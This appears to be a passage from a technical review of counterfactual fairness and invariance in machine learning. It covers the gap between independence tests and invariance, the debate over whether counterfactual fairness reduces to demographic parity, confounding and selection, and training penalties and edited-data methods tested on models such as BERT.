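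Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If Y is 1 in 70% of cases with Z = 1 and in 30% of cases with Z = 0, then Z must affect at least 40% of cases, the difference between the two rates. When the rates are equal, this minimum is zero, but the maximum can still be 100%.

Fawkes and Evans extend the example to larger models by adding variables unrelated to Z or Y. The data can then satisfy every independence anyone might test and still not determine the share of cases that Z affects. They conclude that no set of independences bounds the probability that f(X(z)) equals f(X(z')) for a yes-or-no predictor f.

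If W is a valid adjustment set, independence of the prediction and Z given W is equivalent to distributional invariance given W, which is weaker than counterfactual invariance. Setting Z to a different value for everyone would then leave the distribution of predictions unchanged at each value of W. That may be enough for comparing approval rates, but it is not enough for a stress test.

### Almost no model is an exception

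Fawkes and Evans also prove that among all discrete causal models whose data satisfy the independences that invariance implies, the invariant ones have measure zero, in the sense that a single point on a line has no length. In the example above, the possible models form a line from λ = 0 to λ = ½, and only the point at λ = ½ is invariant.

The proof describes each model by the probabilities of its kinds of case. The probability that Z leaves Y unchanged is a sum of some of these, so it is a well-behaved algebraic function of the model's parameters. Such a function equals 1 either everywhere or almost nowhere. The exclusive-or model satisfies the independences but gives 0, so the function equals 1 almost nowhere.

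A similar argument applies to predictors. In almost all discrete models, a function of the inputs is invariant to Z only if it uses nothing but non-descendants of Z, so if Z affects every input, only constant functions are invariant. This is discouraging for counterfactual fairness, because race or sex may affect nearly everything in a person's record. Kusner and colleagues found non-constant fair predictors in the law-school study only by assuming an equation in which the attribute shifts everyone's score in the same way. Among discrete models, such an equation would be one of the exceptions.

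The "almost all" in the theorem covers every possible mixture of cases, and the result depends on how one divides the input into variables. Suppose that a whole review is a single variable and that Z is the name of the actor in it. In almost all models of this kind, changing the name could also change any other word, so only constant predictors are invariant. But an editor using search-and-replace changes only the name. If one records the name and the remaining text separately, with no arrow from Z to the remaining text, any predictor that uses only the remaining text is invariant. To justify calling a predictor invariant, one therefore has to know what Z does not affect, which independence in the data cannot establish. The theorem leaves open how common useful invariant predictors are in practice.

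### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. They concluded that developers could use demographic parity, the simpler requirement, and skip the causal model. They offered a theorem for each direction of the equivalence.

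Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background terms U are independent of the protected attribute A. Under counterfactual fairness, changing a person's A does not change the distribution of their prediction. Averaging over the people in each group then gives the same distribution of predictions in every group.

The argument from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness starts with any predictor whose output is independent of A. This output is called the person's estimated background term, u, and a new predictor returns u. Changing A does not change u, because background terms never depend on A, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. It makes the same predictions as the old one.

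Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six methods on the law-school data, with four groups defined by race and sex. Three were their versions of Kusner and colleagues' three levels, and one was an ordinary regression on everything. The other two were simple adjustments to the regression's predictions to enforce demographic parity. "Standardising" expresses each prediction as a number of standard deviations from the group's average, then converts it to the scale of the whole population. "Quantile matching" gives someone at the 80th percentile of their group, for example, the prediction at the 80th percentile of the population. The p-values below are from a Kruskal–Wallis test for differences between the groups in how their predictions rank. A small value is evidence of a difference.

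| Method | Root mean squared error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 0.881 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| "Level 1" (race and sex deleted) | 0.933 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Level 2 (inferred knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 (residuals) | 0.908 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Standardising | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Quantile matching | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The two simple methods had lower errors than the second-level predictor, and the test found no difference between groups for any of the three. The simple methods also ranked people within each group in the same order as the full regression. Rosenblatt and Witter found that the three levels ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men very differently from the regression and from one another. They considered this instability a reason to distrust the levels, since someone who does better than another member of their group under unfair conditions should presumably still do so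 under fair ones.

### The correlation that nobody can observe

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the equivalence. Silva was one of the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, and his counterexample is close to the standardising method. Let A be 0 or 1. Each person has two potential scores, X_0 if A is 0 and X_1 if A is 1, but only one of them ever occurs. Across people, the two scores are jointly normal with means μ_0 and μ_1, standard deviations σ_0 and σ_1, and correlation ρ. Assume that A is unrelated to the pair, as it would be in a randomised experiment. The predictor is

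Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A.

Consider a predictor that standardises each person's score within their group, A = 0 or A = 1. If scores are normally distributed in each group, the predictions are standard normal in both, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. Suppose also that a person's predictions under A = 0 and A = 1 are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If someone with A = 0 has a prediction of 2, their prediction had A been 1 would have come from a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, it would also have been 2, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, it would have been 1 on average. If ρ = 0, the person's prediction under A = 0 gives no information about what it would have been under A = 1.

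No data can determine ρ, because nobody has both scores. The standardising method uses only the means and standard deviations, which are easy to estimate. Silva's example is thus a continuous version of the four kinds of case, with ρ corresponding to λ.

This also shows where the second theorem goes wrong. Rosenblatt and Witter take a number calculated from a person's record and label it a background term, but the label doesn't stop A from affecting the record. Silva calls this reification, the mistake of treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with demographic parity need not be fair when the causal model is given in advance, but say their setting is different because they can choose the model. On that reading the theorem is correct, but it does not establish that a prediction is fair under the causal model that describes the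 person affected. In the two-variable example, someone free to choose the model could always choose λ = ½ and declare the outcome invariant.

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity for a predictor that uses only background terms, if those terms are independent of A in the data. The implication can fail for a predictor that also uses recorded features. For example, the predictions of a counterfactually fair predictor that uses the mother's race will differ between racial groups. Silva adds that path-specific fairness has no simple connection to demographic parity.

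In the experiments, the simple methods did well on accuracy and demographic parity, but these results provide little evidence about counterfactual fairness. As Silva points out, Rosenblatt and Witter's "Level 1" was a regression without race and sex, whereas the original first level permits only features that the protected attribute does not affect. The third-level predictor may have failed to satisfy demographic parity because its causal model is wrong, which Kusner and colleagues had warned could happen.

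Silva also disputes the argument about ranking. The three levels use different information, so their rankings are likely to differ when grades are hard to predict. He repeated the exercise using students' true grades and found that the full regression's ranking was fairly weakly related to the true one. A method that preserves the regression's order therefore preserves an order that was not very accurate. Rosenblatt and Witter's wish for rankings that people can understand is still reasonable, but it is a separate requirement.

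### Cancellation that training produces

Anthis and Veitch's equivalence between counterfactual fairness and the matching group measure would contradict these results if it did not assume faithfulness. That assumption rules out exact cancellation and so excludes Silva's predictor.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. This is plausible when the strengths of the effects are unrelated. It is much less plausible for a predictor trained to satisfy an independence, because training adjusts its weights until the independence holds. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, mention that some writers already reject faithfulness for biological systems and policy decisions, where one effect may exist to balance another. Training a model with a penalty on dependence creates the same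 situation.

Suppose a set of film reviews covers comedies and horror films. Half the comedy reviews are of slapstick films and half are of romances, while half the horror reviews are of gory films and half are of ghost stories. In each genre, the reviews of the first subgenre are 70% positive and those of the second are 30% positive. A classifier uses only words that reveal the subgenre, and predicts a positive review for slapstick and gory films and a negative one for the others. It is right 70% of the time. It satisfies demographic parity because it labels half the reviews in each genre positive. It also satisfies equalized odds because, in each genre, it labels as positive 70% of the reviews that are positive and 30% of those that are negative.

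Every word that this classifier uses depends on the film's genre. The classifier is invariant to genre only if, as horror films, all the slapstick comedies would have been gory and all the romances would have been ghost stories. If a slapstick comedy was equally likely to have become either kind of horror film, changing the genre would change the prediction for half the reviews. A penalty for violating either independence would be zero here, and the subgenre words reduce the classifier's errors, so nothing in the training objective would discourage their use.

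Cancellation can also produce a fair predictor. In the car insurer's model, X = A + U, a developer who looks for a linear predictor uncorrelated with A will find a multiple of X − A, which is fair because the effects of A cancel within each person. Silva stresses that this depends on the equation, which uses the same U for a person whatever their value of A. If each value of A had its own background term, the effects would cancel only on average, and no experiment could distinguish the two models.

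Anthis and Veitch's equivalence is safe to apply to a predictor that is independent of Z because it uses only the part of the input that Z does not affect. The equivalence does not justify training a predictor until it passes a test of independence from Z and then inferring that it uses only that part.

### What a hidden common cause does

The examples so far assume that A and the background terms have no common cause. Without that assumption, even a correct equation for the effect of A is not enough. Let

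X = A + U and U = cA + N,

where N is noise that is uncorrelated with A. The equation for U describes an association and not an effect. Changing A would not change U, but the two go together because of some common cause that the data omit.

A developer who doesn't know about the common cause regresses X on A. The slope is 1 + c, and the residual is

X − (1 + c)A = N.

The residual is uncorrelated with A, and if everything is normally distributed, it is independent of A. It therefore satisfies demographic parity, and according to the developer's model it is the background term that a fair predictor should use. Now raise A by one for a particular person. Their U stays the same, so X rises by 1. The term (1 + c)A rises by 1 + c. The residual changes by

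1 − (1 + c) = −c.

If c = 0.5, the developer has over-corrected by half a point for every unit of A. The counterfactually fair predictor is X − A, which equals U. But U is correlated with A, so this predictor violates demographic parity. A developer who tested both predictors for demographic parity would reject it and accept the unfair one.

The regression can even miss the effect of A entirely. If c = −1, that effect and the association with U cancel in the data, so the slope is zero and the residual is X itself. X then passes the test uncorrected, although raising A by one would raise every person's X by one.

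Observational data give only the slope, which is the sum of the effect and c. A slope of 1.5 could mean an effect of 1 with c = 0.5, an effect of 1.5 with c = 0, or no effect with c = 1.5. A developer can separate the effect from c by randomly assigning the nuisance, which breaks its link with any common cause, but this is possible only for a nuisance like the formatting of an answer, not for race.

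The problem is probably common when the protected attribute is race. Fawkes and colleagues point out that in many Western countries a child's race is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood, all of which affect later outcomes. Adding the parents' race to the protected attributes, as Kusner and colleagues suggest, does not remove the difficulty, because the parents' race is correlated with the same circumstances one generation earlier. It is also unclear whether a fair prediction should correct for these circumstances, as in the dispute about Bob's neighbourhood.

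### Measuring sensitivity to hidden common causes

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) develop a way to assess how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to matter, for models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus an error term. They build a counterfactually fair predictor from a model that treats the error terms as independent, which is the usual assumption. They compare this model with one that allows the error terms to be correlated, as they would be if they had a common cause. The analyst sets a limit on the correlation, called the confounding budget, and an algorithm finds the largest unfairness that a correlation within the budget could cause.

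A small linear example shows how correlated errors can do harm even when they are unrelated to A. Suppose that

X_1 = A + E_1 and X_2 = X_1 + E_2,

where A and both error terms have variance 1, and the errors have correlation ρ. An analyst who assumes independent errors regresses X_2 on X_1. The estimated slope is 1 + ρ/2, because X_1 partly stands in for E_2. Raising A by one raises both X_1 and X_2 by one, so the residual of X_2 changes by −ρ/2. With a budget of 0.3, the change could be at most 0.15 in either direction.

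In this example, the analyst could avoid the shift by including A in the second regression. The residual would then be E_2 − ρE_1, which does not depend on A. But the estimated coefficient on A would be −ρ, and someone using a path-specific method might then try to remove a direct effect of A on X_2 that does not exist.

Kilbertus and colleagues apply their method to the law-school data, where a common cause other than knowledge, such as coaching or family support, could affect both a student's exam score and grades. A developer can use the analysis to see how quickly a predictor's fairness deteriorates as the budget grows, but not to choose the right budget, because that depends on how strong the hidden common causes are.

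*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) points out that Kilbertus and colleagues consider only common causes shared by covariates, meaning features other than the protected attribute A. Their analysis therefore excludes a common cause of A and a feature, which is what produced the shift of −c.

### When the data are a selected sample

Selection can associate A with the background terms even if they are unrelated in the population. Fawkes and colleagues frame this in terms of ignorability, the condition that

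X(a) ⊥ A for every value a.

The features that people would have if A were set to a must have the same distribution in every group. Random assignment guarantees this in a trial. Most causal models in the fairness literature also imply it, because they assume that the background terms are mutually independent and that A shares no cause with any other variable.

In the law-school data, ignorability means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who applied. All of them would still have gone to college and taken the entrance exam, and their scores would have had the same distribution as the women's. Fawkes and colleagues doubt this because some of those men might have been discouraged from a legal career if they had been women. The assumption would be very hard to believe for data from the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education.

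Suppose a developer assumes ignorability for sex at birth in the whole population. Inclusion in the data may still depend on features such as grades, which sex and the background terms both influence. Such features are colliders and inclusion is their descendant, so analysing only the included people opens a path between sex and the background terms. The developer can avoid this problem if the data cover everyone or are a random sample. Otherwise, sex and the background terms would be independent in the data only if the influences on inclusion cancelled exactly, which is hard to argue for.

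In some cases, we can prove that ignorability does not hold in both the population and the sample. If it did, a person's chance of inclusion under each sex would have to be proportional to that sex's overall rate of inclusion. In the Adult income data, women's rate is about 0.48 times men's. The data come from a census, and a fixed rule decided who was included, with criteria such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who met the rule was certain to be included, so her chance of inclusion had she been a man would have to be 1/0.48, or about 2.1, which is impossible.

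If sex is unrelated to the background terms in the population, then no model with independent background terms can have the right counterfactuals for the Adult data. Fawkes and colleagues note that the path-specific experiments by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa both rely on such a model. The same proof would work for the law-school data only if women with some combination of scores had more than a 75.3% chance of being in the data. Failing to find such women would not be evidence that the model is right.

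A developer who uses a wrong model of this kind gets demographic parity. Fawkes and colleagues prove that any predictor that is counterfactually fair under a model with independent background terms satisfies demographic parity in the data that the model fits. They argue that it need not have any causal meaning beyond that. Rosenblatt and Witter's title is therefore a reasonable description of what some attempts at counterfactual fairness achieve, but not of the requirement itself.

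Fawkes and colleagues give an example in which this seems unjust. Suppose that a disability halves the time someone can study, and that an applicant with the disability has reached law school anyway. That applicant is probably exceptional, but the model would treat them like an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a fair predictor can reflect how exceptional such applicants are. If the disability never raises anyone's score in the causal model, and the predictor increases with a person's potential scores with and without the disability, then an applicant with the disability gets a prediction at least as high as that of someone with the same score and no disability.

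Silva's inequality is correct, but "at least as high" allows the scores to be equal. If only exceptional people with the disability apply, applicants with and without it may have similar scores. A model fitted to applicants alone would estimate that the disability has little effect, and the predictor would give an applicant with the disability little or no credit for having overcome it. Correcting this would require data on the people who did not apply, or an assumption about them.

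### Fairness under several candidate models

If experts disagree about the causal model, one could require a predictor to be fair under every model they consider plausible. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, explain why this requirement is usually too strict. Each model adds constraints, and as the number of models grows, only constant predictors satisfy them all, which can happen with just two models.

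Independence in the data does not establish invariance, because a hidden common cause may account for part of the association between A and X. Suppose the regression slope of X on A is 1.5. One expert thinks this is entirely the effect of A, and another thinks the effect is 1 and the other 0.5 comes from a common cause. For a predictor wX + vA, raising A by one changes the prediction by 1.5w + v according to the first expert and by w + v according to the second. Both changes are zero only if w = v = 0.

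Russell and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. A predictor is (ε, δ)-approximately fair if, given a person's record, changing A changes their prediction by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, if v = −1.25w, changing A shifts the prediction by 0.25w in opposite directions under the two models. With a tolerance of ε, w can be as large as 4ε, so the predictor can use some of the information in X.

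Their training method works as follows.

1. Fit each candidate causal model to the data.
2. Use each model to generate counterfactual versions of every training record, one for each other value of A.
3. Train the predictor to minimise its ordinary prediction error plus λ times a penalty, where λ here is a weight that the developer sets. For each record and each model, the penalty is the amount by which the change in prediction exceeds ε, or zero if the change is within the tolerance.
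4. Repeat for several values of λ, and keep the smallest one that meets the requirement.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models, and that the real difficulty is obtaining one. This seems right, because if the list leaves out the true model, the method can't establish anything about fairness in the real world, and a longer list makes the predictor less informative. Still, the method turns a dispute about which model to use into a visible trade-off between tolerance and accuracy. Silva, a co-author, later described it as an "early but primitive" step towards methods that report a range of possible counterfactuals.

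*Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) combines causal graphs from several experts by counting each expert's arrows as votes. The algorithm can either pool the votes into one graph and then remove the protected attributes and their descendants, or remove them from each expert's graph before pooling. Any predictor that uses only the remaining variables is fair according to the pooled graph.

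No pooling rule has every property one might want, so we have to choose one. For example, majority votes on separate arrows can produce a loop. Zennaro and Ivanovska avoid this by considering the arrows closest to the prediction first and rejecting any that would complete a loop. A predictor that is fair according to the pooled graph may still be unfair in reality. If two of three experts think that sex does not affect the choice of department, a majority vote drops that arrow and the predictor may use department, but it can then be unfair if the third expert was right.

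### Partly known graphs and bounds

A developer who is sure about some arrows and unsure about others can sort the features into those that A certainly does not affect, those that it certainly affects, and those that it might affect. Using only features from the first group is safe by the non-descendant lemma, whichever of the remaining graphs is true, but it may leave very little to predict with.

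Data can help sort the features only under further assumptions. If a feature is independent of A, faithfulness implies that A does not affect it, since an effect would make the two dependent. Without faithfulness, the feature could be the outcome in the exclusive-or model, which A affects in every case. If a feature is associated with A, the association could come from an effect of A, a hidden common cause or selection, so the feature stays in the uncertain group unless outside knowledge shows whether A affects it.

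Instead of choosing one possible model, an analyst can report bounds, which give the full range of answers that the possible models allow. Suppose the prediction is yes or no, and Z and the input have no common cause. Let p_0 and p_1 be the rates of positive predictions under the two values of Z. The share of cases in which Z affects the prediction is then at least |p_1 − p_0| and at most the smaller of p_0 + p_1 and 2 − p_0 − p_1. If both rates are 0.5, the range is 0 to 100%, and if both are 0.02, it is 0 to 4%.

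For hidden common causes, *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* derives bounds on several measures of causal fairness and trains predictors to remain fair despite confounding. Like the confounding budget, these bounds depend on a limit that somebody has to justify. In the residual example, if we assume that c lies between −0.2 and 0.2, raising A by one changes the residual by at most 0.2, but without a limit on c, the change could be any size.

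An extra assumption about individuals can narrow the range much further. Suppose that changing Z from 0 to 1 never turns a positive prediction into a negative one. Then changes cannot cancel out, the share of cases affected is exactly p_1 − p_0, and equal rates establish invariance. This assumption may be reasonable for some nuisances. For example, if adding bullet points never turns a pass into a fail, and a randomised comparison shows that adding them leaves the pass rate unchanged, then they changed no grades. If bullet points help some answers and hurt others, the same pass rate is compatible with many changed grades, and one has to compare the grades of both versions of each answer to find out.

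## Training when the nuisance factor is named

If the training data record Z for every example, a developer can penalise the model for violating the independence that the causal graph implies. The training objective becomes

prediction error + λ × penalty,

where a larger λ puts more weight on the independence and less on accuracy. The model takes only X as its input, so nobody has to record Z once training is over. A penalty of zero would not guarantee invariance, for the reasons in the previous section, so it takes experiments to find out how much the penalties help.

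### Penalties on the distribution of predictions

Veitch and colleagues measure violations with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions P and Q. For a class Ω of functions, it is

MMD(P, Q) = sup_{ω ∈ Ω} (E_P[ω] − E_Q[ω]).

The MMD is the largest gap between the two distributions in the average of any function in Ω. If Ω contained only the function that returns its input, the MMD would compare the distributions' averages. If Ω is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

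In practice, one chooses a class for which the MMD has a simple formula in terms of a kernel, k(a, b), which measures the similarity between a and b. The usual kernel equals 1 when a = b and falls towards 0 as a and b move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the groups.

A model like the earlier one scores every comedy review 0.5, half the horror reviews 0 and the other half 1. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²), the average similarity is 1 within the comedies, 0.684 within the horror reviews, and 0.779 between the two groups. The squared MMD is 1 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.779, or about 0.13, so the penalty detects a difference that comparing averages would miss, since both groups average 0.5.

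For a label and a nuisance that are each 0 or 1, Veitch and colleagues define two penalties:

- the marginal penalty is the MMD between the predictions for Z = 0 and those for Z = 1;
- the conditional penalty computes the same distance separately among cases with Y = 0 and cases with Y = 1, and adds the two.

The marginal penalty enforces demographic parity, which suits causal-direction data with confounding. The conditional penalty enforces equalized odds, which suits anti-causal data, and also causal-direction data with selection if the association is purely spurious.

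### The first experiments, with BERT

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, a small language model by current standards. For the first test, they planted a nuisance in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery by adding a meaningless suffix to very common words such as "the". The suffix depended on a random variable Z, and they selected the reviews so that Z matched the label, a high or low star rating, 30% of the time. These data are anti-causal because the rating shapes the text. They could produce exact counterfactuals by switching the suffixes.

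Switching the suffix changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty, which matches this structure, and in at least 2.8% with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy. This is the loss calculated earlier for demographic parity, which makes at least 20% of predictions wrong when 30% of one group and 70% of the other have high ratings.

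The second test used a natural nuisance, the sentiment of a review, with its star rating as a proxy. In the causal-direction version, the model predicted whether readers found the review helpful. The researchers created an association between sentiment and helpfulness by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. In the anti-causal version, the model predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, and they created the association by selecting reviews. They then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones, and vice versa, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The matching penalty made the predictions more stable in both versions. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made them less stable than training with no penalty.

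Veitch and colleagues also tested these models on reviews where the association between sentiment and label was weaker or reversed. Models trained without a penalty became much less accurate, and on the causal-direction task they did worse than chance when the association was strongly reversed. Models with a low value of the matching penalty did better on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the training set, where the shortcut still worked.

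The last test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word like "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. The annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve accuracy on the worst-performing combination. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label.

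Together, these tests support choosing the penalty according to the causal structure, but only the test with planted suffixes had exact counterfactuals. Swapping adjectives from a list changes one aspect of sentiment, and the MNLI test measured subgroup accuracy rather than invariance.

### Reweighting the data before applying a penalty

The marginal penalty reduces accuracy on anti-causal data because the label and the nuisance are associated there. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, remove the association first by giving each training example the weight

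u(y, z) = P(y)P(z) / P(y, z).

Rare combinations of the label Y and the nuisance Z get larger weights than common ones, so Y and Z are independent in the weighted data. A perfect classifier then satisfies demographic parity on that data, so the marginal penalty no longer conflicts with accuracy.

One of their tasks was to tell gulls from warblers in images that placed photographs of the birds on backgrounds of water or land. In training, 90% of the images with water showed gulls, and 90% of those with land showed warblers. If the two backgrounds are equally common, each of these combinations makes up 45% of the data and gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. The other two combinations each make up 5% and get a weight of 5. The method requires every combination to occur in the training data, because no weight can make up for a complete absence of, for example, gulls on land.

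With unlimited data, the weights alone would remove the shortcut. With limited data, they make training unstable, since in this example a tenth of the images carry half the total weight. The penalty helps by ruling out models that depend on the background. Makar and colleagues show how this works for a linear model. Let Δ be the difference between the average input for Z = 0 and the average input for Z = 1 in the weighted data. If the MMD is at most τ, the component of the model's coefficient vector along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. A background that fills most of the picture makes Δ large, so even a weak penalty tightly limits how much the model can use it.

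In 20 simulations with the birds, the combination of weights and penalty did best, especially when the test images differed most from the training images. Makar and colleagues also tested a less artificial task, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They removed many healthy women from the training data so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had pneumonia. The table gives the probability that a model scored a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, averaged over five simulations.

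| Training method | Same association as in training | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The conditional penalty is also correct for this causal structure, but it did worse than the combination. Makar and colleagues suspect that splitting each training batch by label as well as by nuisance leaves too few examples in each group for a stable estimate. A developer may therefore choose the right independence condition and still find it hard to enforce. The ordinary model is a weak baseline because it did badly even without a shift and its results varied a lot between simulations.

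A model can also overfit the penalty, so that its MMD is low on the training data but not on new data. To avoid this, Makar and colleagues discard every model whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, and then choose the most accurate of the rest.

### Nuisances with many values

Computing an MMD for every combination of label and nuisance is impractical when either has many values, and it requires grouping when they are continuous. Quinzan and colleagues instead use another kernel-based measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC). At each value of the conditioning variables, it measures the distance between the joint distribution of two quantities and the one they would have if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, this distance is zero everywhere only if the two quantities are conditionally independent. The method estimates these distributions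 by regression, so it doesn't need groups and can handle several nuisances at once.

Quinzan and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction from Veitch and colleagues' theorem, from independence to distributional invariance. They show that a prediction is distributionally invariant if, given a recorded adjustment set S, it is independent of both the nuisance and the other recorded facts about the case. The result assumes that the causal graph is known and that different background terms always produce different values of the recorded variables, so that the record reveals the background terms.

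This requirement is very strong, because a predictor that is a fixed function of the recorded inputs, and is independent of all the inputs outside S once S is fixed, can only be a function of S. At full strength, the method is therefore equivalent to deleting the other inputs. Its practical value comes from weaker settings, which keep some of the information in those inputs. Quinzan and colleagues say that forcing the criterion to zero usually makes predictions too poor to be useful. They recommend setting a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy, such as five percentage points, and then searching for the strongest penalty within that limit.

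To check invariance, they simulated data from known equations and measured how much each case's prediction varied across counterfactual values of the nuisance. As the HSCIC fell, this variance fell too, but the prediction error rose. At some settings, the method had lower error and lower variance than a model that left out the nuisance. On the text-classification structures that Veitch and colleagues studied, the method performed about as well as the MMD penalties. The main practical drawback is that adding the criterion made training between two and several hundred times slower, although approximations can reduce this.

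*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) replaces the kernel criterion with conditional distance correlation, which measures whether, among pairs of cases with similar labels, those that differ more in the nuisance factor also differ more in their predictions. The measure is zero only if prediction and nuisance are independent given the label, so it is a form of the conditional penalty for continuous quantities.

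Kavak and colleagues tested it on three anti-causal image tasks, removing the misleading influence of the nuisances in the test data:

- predicting the pose of a face, with the direction of the lighting as the nuisance;
- predicting the vertical position of a simple shape, with its horizontal position as the nuisance;
- predicting the rotation of a simulated three-dimensional ellipsoid, with its position, brightness and size as nuisances.

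The new penalty did about as well as HSCIC and a related kernel method on the first two tasks, and slightly better than HSCIC on the third. It has one kernel setting to tune instead of three, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the batch size instead of the square, so doubling the batch multiplies the computation by eight instead of four. Convenience is a better reason than accuracy for preferring one of these methods, because the differences in performance are small and each task was run with five random seeds.

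### Training on edited examples

If a developer has both X(z) and X(z') for some cases, the model can learn from the pairs directly, either by adding the edited version to the training data with the same label or by penalising any difference between the two predictions. This avoids the gap between independence and invariance, as Veitch and colleagues point out, because the comparison is within a single case, but good pairs are hard to get.

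For the best-known collection of edited text, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, instead paid people to edit texts so that their labels changed. Editors rewrote negative IMDb reviews as positive ones and the reverse, keeping each text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

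Suppose 70 of 100 reviews containing the word "horror" are negative. If editors reverse the sentiment of every review but leave that word in place, the original and revised reviews together include 100 negative and 100 positive reviews containing "horror", so the word no longer predicts sentiment. The same is true of every other feature the editors leave unchanged, including those nobody has named. The table gives the accuracy of two models on original and revised test reviews.

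| Training reviews | Linear model, original | Linear model, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Adding the revised reviews to the training data improved accuracy on revised test reviews far more than adding the same number of new originals did, but it lowered accuracy on the original test reviews by one or two points. It also helped on text from other sources, where BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

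Results on sentence pairs are less encouraging. Kaushik and colleagues also had editors revise pairs from SNLI, a data set with the same three labels as MNLI. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, classified 73.5% of original test pairs correctly, compared with 77.8% when trained on 8,300 original pairs. On test pairs with a revised first sentence, training on the edited data raised accuracy from 44.6% to 64.6%. In 2020, Huang, Liu and Bowman reported a negative result in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Veitch and colleagues cite it as a sign that models may have difficulty generalising from edited examples.

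One possible reason is that the edits are incomplete. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) models an edit as a shift in a text's features, where the ideal edit shifts only those that should determine the label. Real editors may change just a few of these, particularly if they rely on simple patterns. For example, if editors always replace "wonderful" with "dreadful" but never change remarks about the acting, those remarks appear equally often with both labels. The model then learns to ignore them, as it does "horror".

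Editing the nuisance instead of the label carries the opposite risk, that the edit changes too much. Suppose that Z is the formality of a review, F, and that the model predicts the star rating as wP + vF, where P is the amount of praise. An editor makes reviews more formal but accidentally softens the criticism too, so each edit raises F by 1 and P by 0.2. The prediction stays the same across a pair only if

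0.2w + v = 0.

A model that passes this test perfectly has v = −0.2w. It gives a formal review a lower rating than an informal one with the same amount of praise, so the training has created a dependence on formality. The only other way to pass is to set both weights to zero, which makes the model ignore praise as well.

Edits that reverse the label probably don't always need to be as small as possible. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while keeping them similar to the originals. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification both on similar data and on data from other sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. A freer rewrite can change more of the features that express an opinion, which would reduce the problem of incomplete edits, but it also creates more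 chances to alter something irrelevant.

### Given variables and learned representations

A simulator can produce pairs without an editor's mistakes. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) train world models, which predict what will happen after an action. They show the model the same physical state and action in two contexts that differ in what the model observes but not in the physics, and they penalize any difference between the two predictions.

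The penalty worked well when the model's inputs were variables that the simulator supplied, such as positions. In a block-pushing task, the researchers gave the model a nuisance factor that was strongly correlated during training with where the agent touched the block. They reversed the correlation in the test. Without the penalty, the prediction error was 2.9 times as high in the reversed test as on data like the training set. The penalty reduced the error in the reversed test by 43.9% and 55.2% in the two runs that the researchers had not used to choose its strength, but raised the error on data like the training set by about 4%.

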